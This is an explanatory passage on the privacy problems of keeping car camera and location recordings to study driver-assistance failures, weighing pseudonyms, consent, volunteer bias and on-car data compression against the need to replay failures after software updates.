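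These recordings include video of faces and number plates, and positions that show where the driver lives, works and sees a doctor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers both, because it applies to any information about an identifiable person. The wearables company that supplied Pal and colleagues with data gave participants random pseudonyms and kept no key. Pseudonyms would not protect a driver whose recordings start outside the same house every morning. Cutting off the first and last kilometre of each trip would help, but would also remove any failures that happened there.

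Owners can consent to recording when they buy the car, but their consent doesn't cover the pedestrians it records. If only one owner in ten agreed, collecting the low-sun examples would still be quick, taking about four days instead of nine hours. A greater concern is that volunteers may drive in different places or take over from the system for different reasons than other owners. The drivers in BATON and ADAS-TO chose to fit a device that films the road, so they are unlikely to be typical.

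Processing the images in the car would protect people better. Kuhn describes how David Hallac and colleagues condensed all of a car's sensor and motion data from one second into a short list of numbers, from which they could predict hard braking three seconds ahead. A carmaker could send such numbers and delete the video.

However, engineers cannot run new driving software on a short list of numbers, so they could not check which old failures still apply after an update. Heavily compressed video can be replayed, but Kuhn found that compression made image recognition less accurate, so a replay might show failures that the car would not have with its original images. Carmakers that want to reuse recorded failures after each update have to keep the large, detailed recordings that raise the most privacy concerns.
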